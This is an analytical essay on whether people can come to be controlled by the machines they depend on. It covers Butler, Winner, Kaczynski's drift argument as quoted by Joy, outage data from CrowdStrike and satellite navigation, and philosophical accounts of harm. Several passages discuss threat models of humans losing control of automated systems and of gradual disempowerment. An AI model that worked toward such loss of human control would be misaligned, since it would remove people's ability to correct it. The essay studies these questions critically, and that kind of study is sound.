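# Human dependence on automated systems: whether people can come to be controlled by their own creations, and whether that is a harm

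## The claim that people come to be ruled by their machines

For more than a century and a half, writers have argued that people may end up under the control of the machines they build. People who hand over more and more work and decisions, on this view, can eventually become unable to take them back and have to accept whatever the machines decide. In industry, a manufacturer may let software choose what to order, when and from whom, until nobody on the staff could run the plant without it. In warfare, a ship's crew may let an air-defence system select and fire at incoming missiles because a person could not check each one in time. At home, a family may rely on its devices for the heating, the shopping list and the drive to school, until nobody remembers the route to the school.

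*Automation* means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to handle. *Delegation* means giving a task or decision to another while keeping the authority to take it back. Most people who automate something believe they are delegating it, and whether they are right depends on what sort of control they keep. *Formal control* is the recognised right to approve, change or stop what a system does. The ship's captain has it by rank and the family has it by ownership. *Effective control* is the practical ability to use that right, which takes knowledge, time, skill and an acceptable alternative. A captain with three seconds to judge a radar track has the right to overrule the system but lacks the time to do it. The fear is that people will keep formal control of their machines long after they have lost effective control.

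### From Butler to Winner

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. He had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* in the colony, and six months earlier he had defended the theory in the same newspaper, in a dialogue reprinted in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In the letter, Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and the animals, and asked where its development was heading.

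Butler suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so they gladly do all the work of making machines more powerful. More men each day tended machines or spent their whole working lives improving them, and Butler thought the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time. He did not foresee an uprising, since machines would still need people to build, feed and repair them, much as people need their livestock. He supposed that machines would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs.

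Butler closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he wrote, the impossibility proves that servitude has already begun. His tone is playful, but the argument infers servitude too quickly. People could not fill in all the world's wells without mass death, yet they are not ruled by wells. Such a case establishes only dependence, which is reliance on a system whose withdrawal would cause serious loss before anyone could find a substitute.

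Samuel Butler returned to the problem in *Erewhon*. Byrne's late-1970s essay *Technology and Human Existence* quotes the characters' reasoning that suddenly losing steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food. They decide to bear the loss anyway. Byrne also cites the designer Buckminster Fuller's remark that half of humanity would be dead in two weeks if all the machines went into the ocean. These are guesses, but the reasoning is sound enough. Machines have allowed the population to grow, and suddenly giving them up would cause famine.

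Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of messages and control in machines and living things), wrote with more hope. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he welcomed the automatic factory because it could free people from drudgery and leave them to supervise, invent and make art. But he also warned that automatic machines would deprive workers of the one thing they had to sell, their labor. Machines able to learn might escape human control if people supervised them carelessly, and a device that could not think abstractly might miss every human value except usefulness. Wiener thought the outcome depended largely on whether people used the machines for human benefit or only for profit, though he later added that a machine may act too fast for anyone to correct it.

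By the 1970s, complaints that technology had escaped human control were common, even among serious thinkers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had gone far beyond any human control; the economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that Americans were becoming servants of the machine they had made to serve them. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) collected such statements and asked what they could mean. He admitted that the idea seems bizarre on the surface, and he considered two objections. George Kateb, a defender of utopian thought, had scoffed at the notion that machines would develop a will of their own and make people their servants. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, had written that "Men may be captives, but only of other men," and complained that talk of people in the grip of their weapons hides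 the officials who order the weapons.

Winner thought both objections made a great deal of sense, but he answered that technology can be out of control without having a will. He argued that large technical systems cast doubt on three ordinary beliefs: that people understand what they have made, that it stays under their control, and that it is a neutral tool whose good or harm depends on how it is used. Hardly anyone understands more than a small part of the systems that keep them alive. Weapons programmes, motorways and power networks seem to expand by their own momentum. People keep what Winner called a "nominal presence" in such systems while obeying the systems' requirements.

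The best small example in Winner's book comes from the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who ran an institution for psychotic children and tried to observe how each new appliance affected it. A device's advantages were always obvious at once, but its drawbacks took so long to show that the staff already relied on it by then. No single drawback seemed worth the trouble of giving the device up, but together they had changed the life of the institution markedly for the worse. This happened without anyone making a foolish choice, and it didn't require a machine with a mind of its own.

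Winner described something similar in whole societies, which he called "technological drift". Many innovations, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no one foresaw. People who stand to lose from the change often learn of it only after it has taken hold, when organising against it can win them compensation at most. Meanwhile they come to need the car, the supermarket chain and the telephone, for which they have no ready alternatives. Winner remarked that because nobody is forcing them, the question of freedom seldom comes up.

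Byrne distinguished between technologies that no single person can control, those that no group or institution can control, and those that the human race as a whole cannot control. A single householder cannot control an electricity grid, but a regulator or a parliament may be able to. A claim about humanity therefore needs cases where collective action fails too. Byrne thought that logic alone could neither prove nor disprove that such cases exist.

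### The drift argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a much shorter version of the claim in *Wired* magazine, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which does not name Kaczynski until the next page.

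Over 17 years, Kaczynski murdered three people with bombs and wounded many others, including the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. The passage comes from his manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed jointly with *The New York Times*, under duress, in an attempt to end the bombings. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but added that this did not refute the reasoning. Joy was right to judge the two separately, because the truth of the premises does not depend on who wrote them, and they do not excuse the crimes.

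Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can, and that people let these machines make their own decisions. From there the argument has five premises:

1. Society and its problems become more and more complex, while machines become more and more intelligent.
2. Machine decisions bring better results than human ones.
3. People therefore let machines make more and more of their decisions.
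4. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are so complex that people cannot make them competently.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

He concludes that the machines are in effective control, although nobody surrendered power to them and no machine seized it.

Much of the argument's force comes from the fact that each person who accepts a machine's decision gets a better result by doing so, and the loss appears only when all these choices are taken together. Joy makes the same observation about new technologies in general, where small advances, each reasonable by itself, add up to great power and great danger. He also reports telling Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about his worries that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get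 used to them, and he seems to have been at peace with that. But if Kaczynski is right, getting used to the changes is how people come to be ruled by machines, because people who adjust to every step never reach one they would refuse.

The opening supposition, that machines do everything better, is stronger than the argument needs. It would be enough if their decisions were better, or looked better to the people choosing, in the areas on which everything else depends, such as power, food, money and defence. Winner's systems had very little intelligence in them, and he still found people unable to direct them. But a weaker supposition also weakens the argument, because where machines are good at some decisions and bad at others, people stay in practice at the rest and are better placed to check the machines.

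Kaczynski's premise about competence is that decisions will become too complex for people to make, not that people will forget how to make them. Loss of skill would lead to the same outcome, but it is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. The argument also has a gap, because someone who cannot make a decision may still be able to judge its result. Passengers who could not land an aircraft know whether it has landed. A government that could never work out the schedule of a national grid can see whether the lights are on, and can say which customers should come first in a shortage. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if this coarser oversight fails too. The passage gives no reason to think that it must, though it might fail if, for instance, bad results arrived decades late or people needed a machine to measure them.

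People might withdraw from a bad system of machine decisions piece by piece, much as engineers retire power stations without a blackout by building the replacement first. Kaczynski, like the characters in *Erewhon*, instead pictures the whole system stopping at once. His partial reply, elsewhere in the text that The Washington Post printed, was that modern technology is one tightly organised system, so anyone who wants to keep some of it has to keep most of it. Winner also stressed how closely the parts of large systems are connected. How far that is true surely varies from one system to another, and this matters because a society that can replace its machines one at a time has kept a good part of its effective control.

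Finally, the conclusion goes a little further than the premises. If people have lost effective control, machines have not necessarily gained it, since nobody may have it. The premises support only the claim that the machines' outputs determine what happens and no one is in a position to overrule them. This is weaker than the claim that people are ruled by a being with purposes of its own, and it meets Kateb's objection because it does not require the machine to have a will. It would still be serious, because nobody could correct bad outputs.

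### What sets drift apart from revolt and from rule by owners

Kaczynski expressly set aside the possibility that machines would revolt and take power from people. Joy, by contrast, worried most about things that copy themselves (robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized devices) and so might spread beyond anyone's control. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. Relinquishment suits dangers that people can identify in advance, but it is poorly suited to a gradual drift into dependence, which may come through a long series of useful inventions with no dangerous one to give up.

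The manifesto also treats rule by the machines' owners as a separate case. If people do keep control, Kaczynski writes, a tiny elite will hold the large systems, and everyone else will live at its mercy because it will no longer need their labour. The elite might kill them, reduce their numbers through propaganda, or keep them fed, occupied and content. Melman's remark about captives of other men is right in this case, since somebody does have effective control, and the remedy would be to take power away from them. In the drift argument, the owners lack control along with everyone else. A related worry, which later writers call gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence because the economy and the state stop needing them.

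Drift and rule by owners can be hard to tell apart, and some people benefit from the confusion. Winner recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse and is struck that so many people accepted it. When a company or a ministry announces that nobody can switch a system off any more, it is worth checking whether someone could but does not want to.

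Whether the drift happens is a factual question, which depends on whether people really do pass decisions to machines in this way, whether they then lose the ability to judge or reverse them, and how often they have managed to take decisions back. The drift argument does not settle the separate question of value, whether the result would be bad. Kaczynski himself wrote that no one can guess how machines left to themselves would behave, which allows that they might serve people very well. Butler thought that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. Kaczynski also compared people in the care of a kindly elite to domestic animals, but he meant it as a condemnation, writing that they might be happy but would certainly not be free. Someone could accept every premise of the drift argument and agree with Butler, or agree with Kaczynski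 about freedom and think that the drift will never happen.

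## What it means to depend on a machine

People depend on machines to different degrees. A household that loses its dishwasher has to wash dishes by hand, while a patient who loses a dialysis machine may die. To judge how heavily someone depends on a system, we need to know how much they lose each day without it, how long they would need to get a tolerable substitute working, and who can withdraw it.

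Let *L* be the daily loss after people have improvised as well as they can, and *T* the number of days it takes to prepare a substitute. If the daily loss stays steady, a sudden withdrawal causes a total loss of *L × T*. People who get *N* days' notice and start work at once go without for only *T − N* days, so they lose *L × (T − N)*, or nothing if the notice is at least *T* days. In practice the daily loss is seldom steady. It may be zero while a reserve lasts and then climb steeply.

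A hypothetical hospital has two computer systems, one for scheduling operations and one for medication records. Losing either costs £200,000 a day in cancelled treatment and extra staff. The hospital can replace the scheduling system in 2 days and the medication system in 90. A sudden failure would therefore cost £400,000 for the scheduling system and £18 million for the medication system, although a manager who compared only daily costs would rank them equally.

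Suppose the supplier of the medication system can switch it off remotely. The hospital would pay up to £18 million to avoid losing the system without warning, and the supplier knows it. If the hospital ran the software on its own machines, an accidental failure would cost just as much, but the supplier could not threaten to shut the system down. A contract guaranteeing 90 days' notice would protect the hospital nearly as well, provided that the supplier honoured it and the hospital used the time to prepare.

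### Reliance, addiction and shared work

Reliance is using a system in the expectation that it will work. A cook relies on a food processor but has a knife in the drawer, so losing the machine costs a few minutes. People can also depend on something without consciously relying on it. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, a study for the UK Space Agency, observed that critical sectors often depend on satellite navigation without explicitly knowing it. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems, of which the American GPS is the best known.)

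Addiction is a disorder of wanting, in which a person keeps using something despite the harm and finds it hard to stop. A gambling addict would be better off if slot machines vanished. But the people Byrne mentions, who need dialysis or a device that regulates the heartbeat, would be much worse off without their machines, and their wanting them is not a disorder.

People who divide their labour also depend on one another. A baker needs the miller's flour and the miller needs the baker's business, so each can hurt the other by withdrawing and each has a reason not to. The dependence becomes unequal when one side can manage without the other for much longer, as the supplier of the medication system probably could. Butler's machines needed people to feed and repair them, but a steam engine, unlike the baker or the miller, has nothing to lose by stopping, and no bargaining is possible between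 the engine and its users.

### What turns dependence into control

A person can decide what a thing is for without being able to make it or do its work by hand. Byrne felt quite in control of his hammer and saw, though he could not easily have made either without the steel industry. He also imagined an industrialist who fully controlled complicated factories but would struggle to hammer a nail into a board.

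A supplier who can say "do this or I turn it off" controls a customer who depends on the machine, to the extent that the threat works. A machine with no purposes makes no threats, so it can be said to control people only if its output at least determines what they do, and not just whether they are able to do it. A dialysis machine keeps a patient alive but doesn't determine what she does with her days. Software that sets the order in which patients receive dialysis is a better example of a machine that might control people.

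A person can depend on a machine without being controlled by it. A diabetic who measures her blood sugar before injecting insulin would inject a different dose if the meter gave a different reading, and she may have no second meter to check it against. Yet it would be odd to say that the meter controls her, because she and her doctor chose the target, they can change it tomorrow, and she will probably replace the meter if its readings stop matching how she feels. A machine controls people, in the sense that the drift argument needs, when its outputs determine what they do, they cannot reject bad outputs without unbearable hardship, and they cannot change the aims it works towards. Dependence makes outputs hard to reject, but it does not by itself meet the other two conditions.

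Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. But these have to exist in practice. If replacing a system would take ten years, the option is of little use to someone who needs it this week.

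### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which organisations install to protect their computers from attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 others, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

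Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president of CrowdStrike, told a US House committee that the cause was a single input in the update for which the software had no rule (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). He said the company's checks had not caught the mismatch because nothing like it had happened before.

The case does not quite fit the definition, because hardly anyone needed Falcon itself that morning. An organisation would most likely not have noticed a day without it. Organisations depended on their computers, and by installing Falcon they had given CrowdStrike the ability to withdraw those computers. Those who can withdraw a system therefore include anyone who can break it by mistake, in this case a company that customers were paying for protection.

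Repair times varied considerably. CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one by one. Meyers reported that about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned American hospitals' internet addresses from outside and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the affected services whose recovery they timed this way, 58.1 per cent were back within 6 hours and 7.8 per cent were out for more than 48. Such scans can show that a hospital's records system has stopped responding, but not whether staff found a workaround or whether any patient was harmed.

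Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the outage from inside ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. They counted 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Most machines recovered after a restart, staff repaired 729 by hand, and most devices were working again within 24 hours. The hospitals were lucky that the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the patient records and many of the servers that deliver them were idle.

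Dennis and colleagues also cite an average of more than 24 days for hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a successful cyberattack. The same computers can resemble the invented scheduling system or come much closer to the medication system, depending on what caused the outage, and a single restoration time for the hospital's computers would hide that difference.

### Losing satellite navigation

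The economists Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that satellite navigation is worth £13,622 million a year to Britain. They estimate that a sudden seven-day outage would cost the country £7,644 million, about 29 times the average weekly benefit.

This is possible because the two figures compare the present with different situations. The benefit compares it with a world in which satellite navigation never became the main system and people organised their work in other ways. The loss compares it with the same world after the signals stop, when much of the equipment and skill for the older methods has gone. Dividing the loss by one week's benefit gives a rough measure of how far people have given up their alternatives. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from Flytkjær and Sabri, apart from the last column.

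| Use | Benefit in a year | Loss in a 7-day outage | Loss divided by one week's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking emergency vehicles and staff | 110.4 | 1,968.7 | about 930 |
| Farming | 524.4 | 223.6 | 22 |
| Road navigation | 3,956.4 | 1,599.4 | 21 |
| Aviation | 187.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Finance | 1.7 | none | 0 |

Airliners carry other navigation equipment, and stock exchanges have clocks that stay accurate for more than a week without a satellite signal. Emergency services benefit modestly from tracking their vehicles but have built their dispatching around it. Ports are also vulnerable, because their automatic cranes would stop and they have nothing to replace them, which would cost £1,309 million in a week-long outage.

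The American study *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) describes how shipping came to depend on GPS despite gaining almost nothing from it. Mariners already had adequate methods, including a ground-based radio system called Loran. But the Loran signal was then turned off in favour of GPS, so an outage would now hurt ports and pleasure boats badly.

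People can use a system more without depending on it more. When Flytkjær and Sabri compared their estimate with one from 2017, they found that growth in use had raised the expected loss by £1,173.9 million, while better back-ups had lowered it by £1,171.1 million. The loss from road navigation fell by about 16 per cent, even though the new study assumed an outage two days longer. Drivers had moved from dedicated devices to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and mobile masts.

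All these totals are rough. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that a 30-day outage also affecting the Russian, European and Chinese systems would cost the United States $1 billion a day, or perhaps $1.5 billion in the planting season. The British figure works out at about £1.1 billion a day, for a much smaller economy. Emergency services make up nearly half the British loss, whereas the American study set out to measure the private sector, but this explains only part of the gap. The British economists also used data from 2019 and took their interviewees' word about back-ups, which they say may have made the results too optimistic. The UK Government's *Cutting edge timing technology to protect vital services* still repeats their estimate of £1.4 billion for a 24-hour outage.

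The operators of satellite navigation systems could withdraw their signals. The American military runs GPS, Russia and China run their own systems, and the European Union runs Galileo under civilian control. Many receivers can use more than one system, so no single operator can cut everyone off. But the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam, and a driver reportedly once did so at an airport by accident.

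### Forster's Machine

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells where one worldwide Machine supplies air, light, food, music and conversation. They have divided its upkeep so finely that nobody understands the whole. When the Machine begins to decay, gasping noises interrupt the music and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain, then get used to it. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, breaks down too. Nobody can repair it, and when the Machine stops, the people in the cells die.

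In Forster's story, people would die without the Machine, no substitute will ever be ready, and there is no one to persuade or bargain with. To make people this dependent, Forster had to remove anyone who understands the whole Machine, any repair system independent of it, and any means of leaving. People could once visit the surface with respirators, but the Central Committee abolishes the respirators. Advanced thinkers do not mind, because they already consider such trips foolish. The reasoning behind the closing of Loran was somewhat similar, since an alternative that nobody uses looks like waste.

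Forster's story is not evidence that any of this will happen. Kuno, the main character's son, has also seen people living on the surface without the Machine, so in the story the human race can survive its loss even though Kuno's civilisation cannot.

### Whether switching off would be suicide

Kaczynski's last premise is that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This is true only if the daily loss is close to total, a substitute takes longer to put in place than anyone's reserves last, and the shutdown comes without warning. Satellite navigation does not fully meet any of these conditions. Losing it for a week would be a national emergency in Britain, and some people would die because ambulances came late, but the country would survive.

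A defender of the premise can fairly reply that it concerns machines taken together. Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that only the satellite signals fail and that existing back-ups work as planned, and they note that a severe solar storm might also bring down the power supply and other satellite services. At ECU Health, nurses kept giving medication using newly issued mobile phones, many of which the update had not affected. In a wider failure, the phones might have failed too. Losing several systems at once can easily do more harm than the separate losses added together, because each system was part of the fallback for the others.

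Even so, people rarely need to switch everything off to correct something. ECU Health's technicians recovered many of the crashed machines by deleting one faulty file. A grid operator can change how software allocates electricity without cutting the power. If a system does have to go, people can build its replacement first, as engineers do with power stations. The notice is then at least as long as the time needed to replace the system, so *L × (T − N)* falls to zero. People would be trapped only if they could neither fix part of a system nor replace it gradually.

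### Keeping a way back

A fallback system reduces the daily loss from an outage, but it takes money and often years to build. Britain is now funding eLoran, a successor to Loran that sends strong radio signals from the ground. RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) quoted a price of about £50 million over 15 years for a usable system with three masts. Spatial Source's *UK commits £155 million for PNT resilience* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the UK Government set aside £71 million to begin work on eLoran and £68 million for a national timing centre, as part of a wider package. Vallance, in *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*, gave 2030 as the date for the service. The £71 million is about a twentieth of the estimated loss from a single day's outage, but an outage could come during the four or five years before the service is ready.

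Keeping expert staff shortens the repair when a system fails. ECU Health employed 19 clinical informaticists, specialists who work between the wards and the IT department, and seven people to train staff. During the outage they phoned every unit manager, visited the wards, and put sticky notes on machines that had already been reported. Such staff have to be paid all the time, though their value is hard to see on an ordinary day. Old equipment is also of little use without people who know how to work it. Flytkjær and Sabri doubt that many users could go back to paper maps and sextants, because the skills have declined as the instruments have fallen out of use.

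Rehearsals test whether the fallback works and whether people can carry it out. ECU Health had a response plan with command centres and set procedures, yet about two hours passed between the first crashes and the call to the executive in charge. Flytkjær and Sabri cite a 2011 Royal Academy of Engineering finding that back-ups independent of satellites were often missing, poorly maintained or not exercised enough. But rehearsals reduce output, and in a hospital they can be dangerous. Tully and colleagues note that emergency procedures during computer failures are associated with more medical errors, so a hospital that practises them on a working ward takes on a little of the risk it wants to reduce.

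Organisations can also limit who can withdraw a system and how much of it they can withdraw at once. CrowdStrike now releases this kind of update to successively larger groups of machines, so that it can reverse a bad one early, and gives customers more say over when they receive it. But customers who wait for others to test an update go longer without its protection against new attacks.

Whether all this is worth the money depends on how likely a failure is. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* concludes that the loss of $1 billion a day far outweighs the cost of back-ups, but that compares a certain cost with a loss that may never happen. Suppose that a fallback costing £300,000 a year could halve the invented hospital's daily loss from a failure of either system. For the medication system, the fallback would save £9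 million in each failure, so it would pay for itself if failures happened more than once every 30 years on average. For the scheduling system, it would save only £200,000 in each failure, so it would not be worth the money even if the system failed once a year.

A hospital doing this sum also counts only its own losses. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found indications that organisations using precise time signals gain too little from back-ups to buy enough protection against the wider economic damage. A port that installs a spare timing system pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to shops and factories that would otherwise have run out of goods.

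## What would make dependence a harm

A port that loses its satellite signal for a week can calculate its losses. It is harder to say whether depending on a machine harms people while the machine still works. Some writers think it does, because it makes people's lives less secure or because the machine takes over too much of what they would otherwise do themselves. Others think dependence does no harm until something fails, and that even then people may be better off overall. They disagree partly about what counts as a harm.

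### Three accounts of harm

On the *counterfactual* account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem defends this view in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, but he counts five serious objections to it. On the *temporal* account, someone suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. On the *non-comparative* account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, whatever she had before or might have had instead.

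In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) tests these accounts on invented cases. In one, Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried them, so the counterfactual account implies that Robin is harmed, when he seems only to have missed a present. In another, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still not badly off, so the non-comparative account cannot explain why she seems to have been harmed. In a third, a patient born with a painful condition has never been better off, so the temporal account implausibly implies that she is not harmed.

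Unruh proposes combining two of the accounts, so that a person suffers a harm if her welfare is below a threshold or below a comparison level. Unruh sets the threshold at the neutral point between a good state and a bad one, and the comparison level at the person's previous well-being. The combined account covers both the patient and the professor.

Unruh writes about harm in some respect, which can come with a larger benefit. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Dependence could likewise be a harm and still be worth accepting.

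### Someone who has never lived otherwise

Suppose Ines grows up in a town where machines grow and cook the food, diagnose illnesses and share out the electricity. She is healthy and content, and neither she nor anyone her age could do these things without the machines.

On the temporal account, Ines has not been harmed, because she never had the abilities or independence she lacks. Her grandmother, who once ran a farm and has forgotten how, may have been harmed, much as the professor was. So the account can imply that only one of two women with the same inability has been harmed.

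The counterfactual account compares Ines's life with the life she would otherwise have had, and there may be no such life. If the town had never automated, people would have met and conceived children at different times, and Ines would almost certainly not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Derek Parfit, who asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even without railways and motor cars. If Ines's life is worth living, the decision to automate has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

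Events after her birth are easier to judge. If the town closes its last cookery school when Ines is ten, we can ask how her life would have gone with lessons. But it is unclear whether the closure harms her or whether, like Robin, she has only missed a benefit. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman proposes comparing the result of what someone did with what would have happened if he had done nothing. That works well for a vandal who smashes the town's ovens, but less well for a council that lets the school close by not renewing its budget, because the council arguably did nothing.

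On the non-comparative account, an action harms people if it leaves them below some threshold, so no baseline is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* applies this to people not yet born, whom an action can harm by bringing them into existence below the threshold, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Whether Ines is harmed then depends on what the threshold includes. She is well above it if only health, food and contentment count, but may be below it if a decent life requires some say in how the town runs. The threshold alone also misses some clear harms. A thief who takes a rich man's new convertible harms him without pushing him below any plausible threshold, and a prosperous town could likewise lose a lot to its machines before anyone in it was badly off.

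According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin understands harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. On her view, Ines's contentment matters a great deal. In Forster's story, Kuno longs to leave the underground cells and his mother does not, so the same way of life could harm him without harming her.

On all these accounts, an outage would harm Ines. If the machines stop when she is forty and she goes hungry for a month, she is worse off than before, worse off than if they had kept working, badly off, and living in a way she surely does not want. The accounts differ on whether she is harmed in the years before the failure, while the machines still work.

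There may also be harm that no one in particular inflicted. Unruh imagines that Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not. On the counterfactual account, Tim suffers no harm, even though his nose is broken. Unruh replies that being in a harmed state differs from having been harmed by someone, and that the counterfactual account is better suited to explaining who is responsible. This distinction is useful for the drift argument, in which any company that declined to automate would soon lose its customers to one that did. The customers might all end up in a harmed state even though no single company's choice made a difference to them.

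Parfit also thought that a choice could be wrong even if it made nobody worse off. He imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the bad period would not have existed without that choice, but he thought that the fall in quality of life must still count against the choice. A town that lets its farms and hand tools decay because the machines are working well could be making the same kind of choice. Anyone who agrees with Parfit can object to the town's choice without showing that it makes Ines or her descendants worse off.

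### Risk without failure

During the quiet years Ines is at risk, and philosophers disagree about whether a risk can itself be a harm. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson defines a *pure* risk as one that never leads to the harmful event and that the possible victims don't know about. He imagines Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never finds out about the condition.

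Stefánsson argues that a pure risk can be a harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that it cannot, because a risk does not by itself interfere with anyone's interests, though imposing one may still be wrong. Bowen (2021), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, concludes that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most. In his opening case, a woman's housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. Even if the gun does not fire and she never finds out, what the housemate did is appalling. Bowen can accept this because he thinks the moral importance of risk does not come from its being harmful.

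Rowe's view seems more persuasive for dependence. If the machines run perfectly until Ines dies and she never worries about them, it is hard to name anything in her life that went worse because they might have failed. Someone who counts safety itself as part of a good life will disagree.

A risk that people know about can harm them even if the system never stops working. They may worry, pay for back-ups, or make concessions to whoever can switch the system off. If the invented hospital pays its supplier not to shut down the medication system, for example, it has lost that money.

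All of these are bad effects of dependence. If dependence is bad only because of its effects, people can deal with it by keeping reserves, buying from several suppliers and demanding notice. Anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself has to find something wrong with Ines's life that would remain if the machines never failed and nobody ever took advantage of her.

### The benign view

Hardly anyone in a rich country could grow a year's food, set a broken leg or keep a power grid running, and few people consider this a misfortune. Someone who tried to do it all would spend most of her time growing food, probably badly, and might die of a treatable illness such as appendicitis. Depending on farmers gives other people time to become doctors, who in turn help farmers live longer. If depending on a farmer for wheat is harmless, it is not obvious why depending on a machine that grows the same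 wheat would be harmful.

Depending on a machine is in some ways better than depending on a person. A disabled man who needs his brother's help to get dressed has to fit in with his brother's plans and moods, and may feel like a burden. With a machine that did the job well, he could get up when he liked and enjoy his brother's company for its own sake. He would still be dependent, but it would be strange to say he was worse off.

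Avoiding dependence can also lead to deaths. If software reads scans more accurately than doctors do, a hospital that has doctors read them anyway, to keep in practice, will miss some cancers the software would have caught. Often people lose only drudgery when a machine takes over a task. Danaher (2019) goes further in *Automation and Utopia*, arguing that a job is usually bad for the person who has it, even if she does not notice, and that we should hurry to automate work.

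A critic can reply that farmers are different because there are many of them, they are unlikely to all fail on the same day, and they need their customers' money. This supports having several machines of different designs and keeping their owners in competition, but it does not show that depending on machines is wrong in itself. A defender of the benign view can also accept that machines will sometimes fail disastrously, and ask whether the failures would kill more people than the machines save.

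### Lives saved and lives risked

Suppose a country of 10 million people adopts a system that saves 100 lives a year, perhaps by catching infections early, but adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would kill *F* people. The expected number of deaths from failure is 0.01 × *F* a year, which equals the 100 lives saved when *F* is 10,000. If a failure would kill fewer people than that, the system saves lives on average.

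At the break-even point, nobody's yearly chance of dying changes if deaths are spread evenly across the population. The system removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from an infection and adds an equal chance of dying in a failure. Some people would think 10,000 deaths at once worse than 100 deaths a year for a century, because a disaster on that scale can cause hospitals and governments to collapse. If that is their reason, they should count those further losses too.

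The country's experience could be very misleading. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the system will run for 50 years without a failure. People would then have seen it save 5,000 lives with no apparent harm, and might conclude that the warnings had been foolish. But the same record would be just as likely if a failure could kill 50,000 people.

The answer also depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which nobody could measure directly for a system that had never failed. The break-even failure is one that kills 5,000 people if the true figure is 2 per cent, and 100,000 if it is 0.1 per cent.

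Dependence makes *F* grow. Imagine that a failure in the first year would kill only 2,000 people, because hospital staff still remember the older methods, and that the number rises by 500 a year as hospitals give those methods up. At first the system saves 80 lives a year on balance. By the seventeenth year the expected balance is zero, and then it turns negative, although the machine works as well as it did at the start. A country that calculated this balance only once, before adopting the system, would have the wrong answer for most of the system's life.

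Even an up-to-date estimate of expected deaths leaves out whether the country can change its mind. If the country learns that the risk is higher than it thought, it can correct the mistake only if it can still drop the system. A reversible system is therefore better than an irreversible one with the same expected deaths. The estimate also omits whether the survivors could rebuild.

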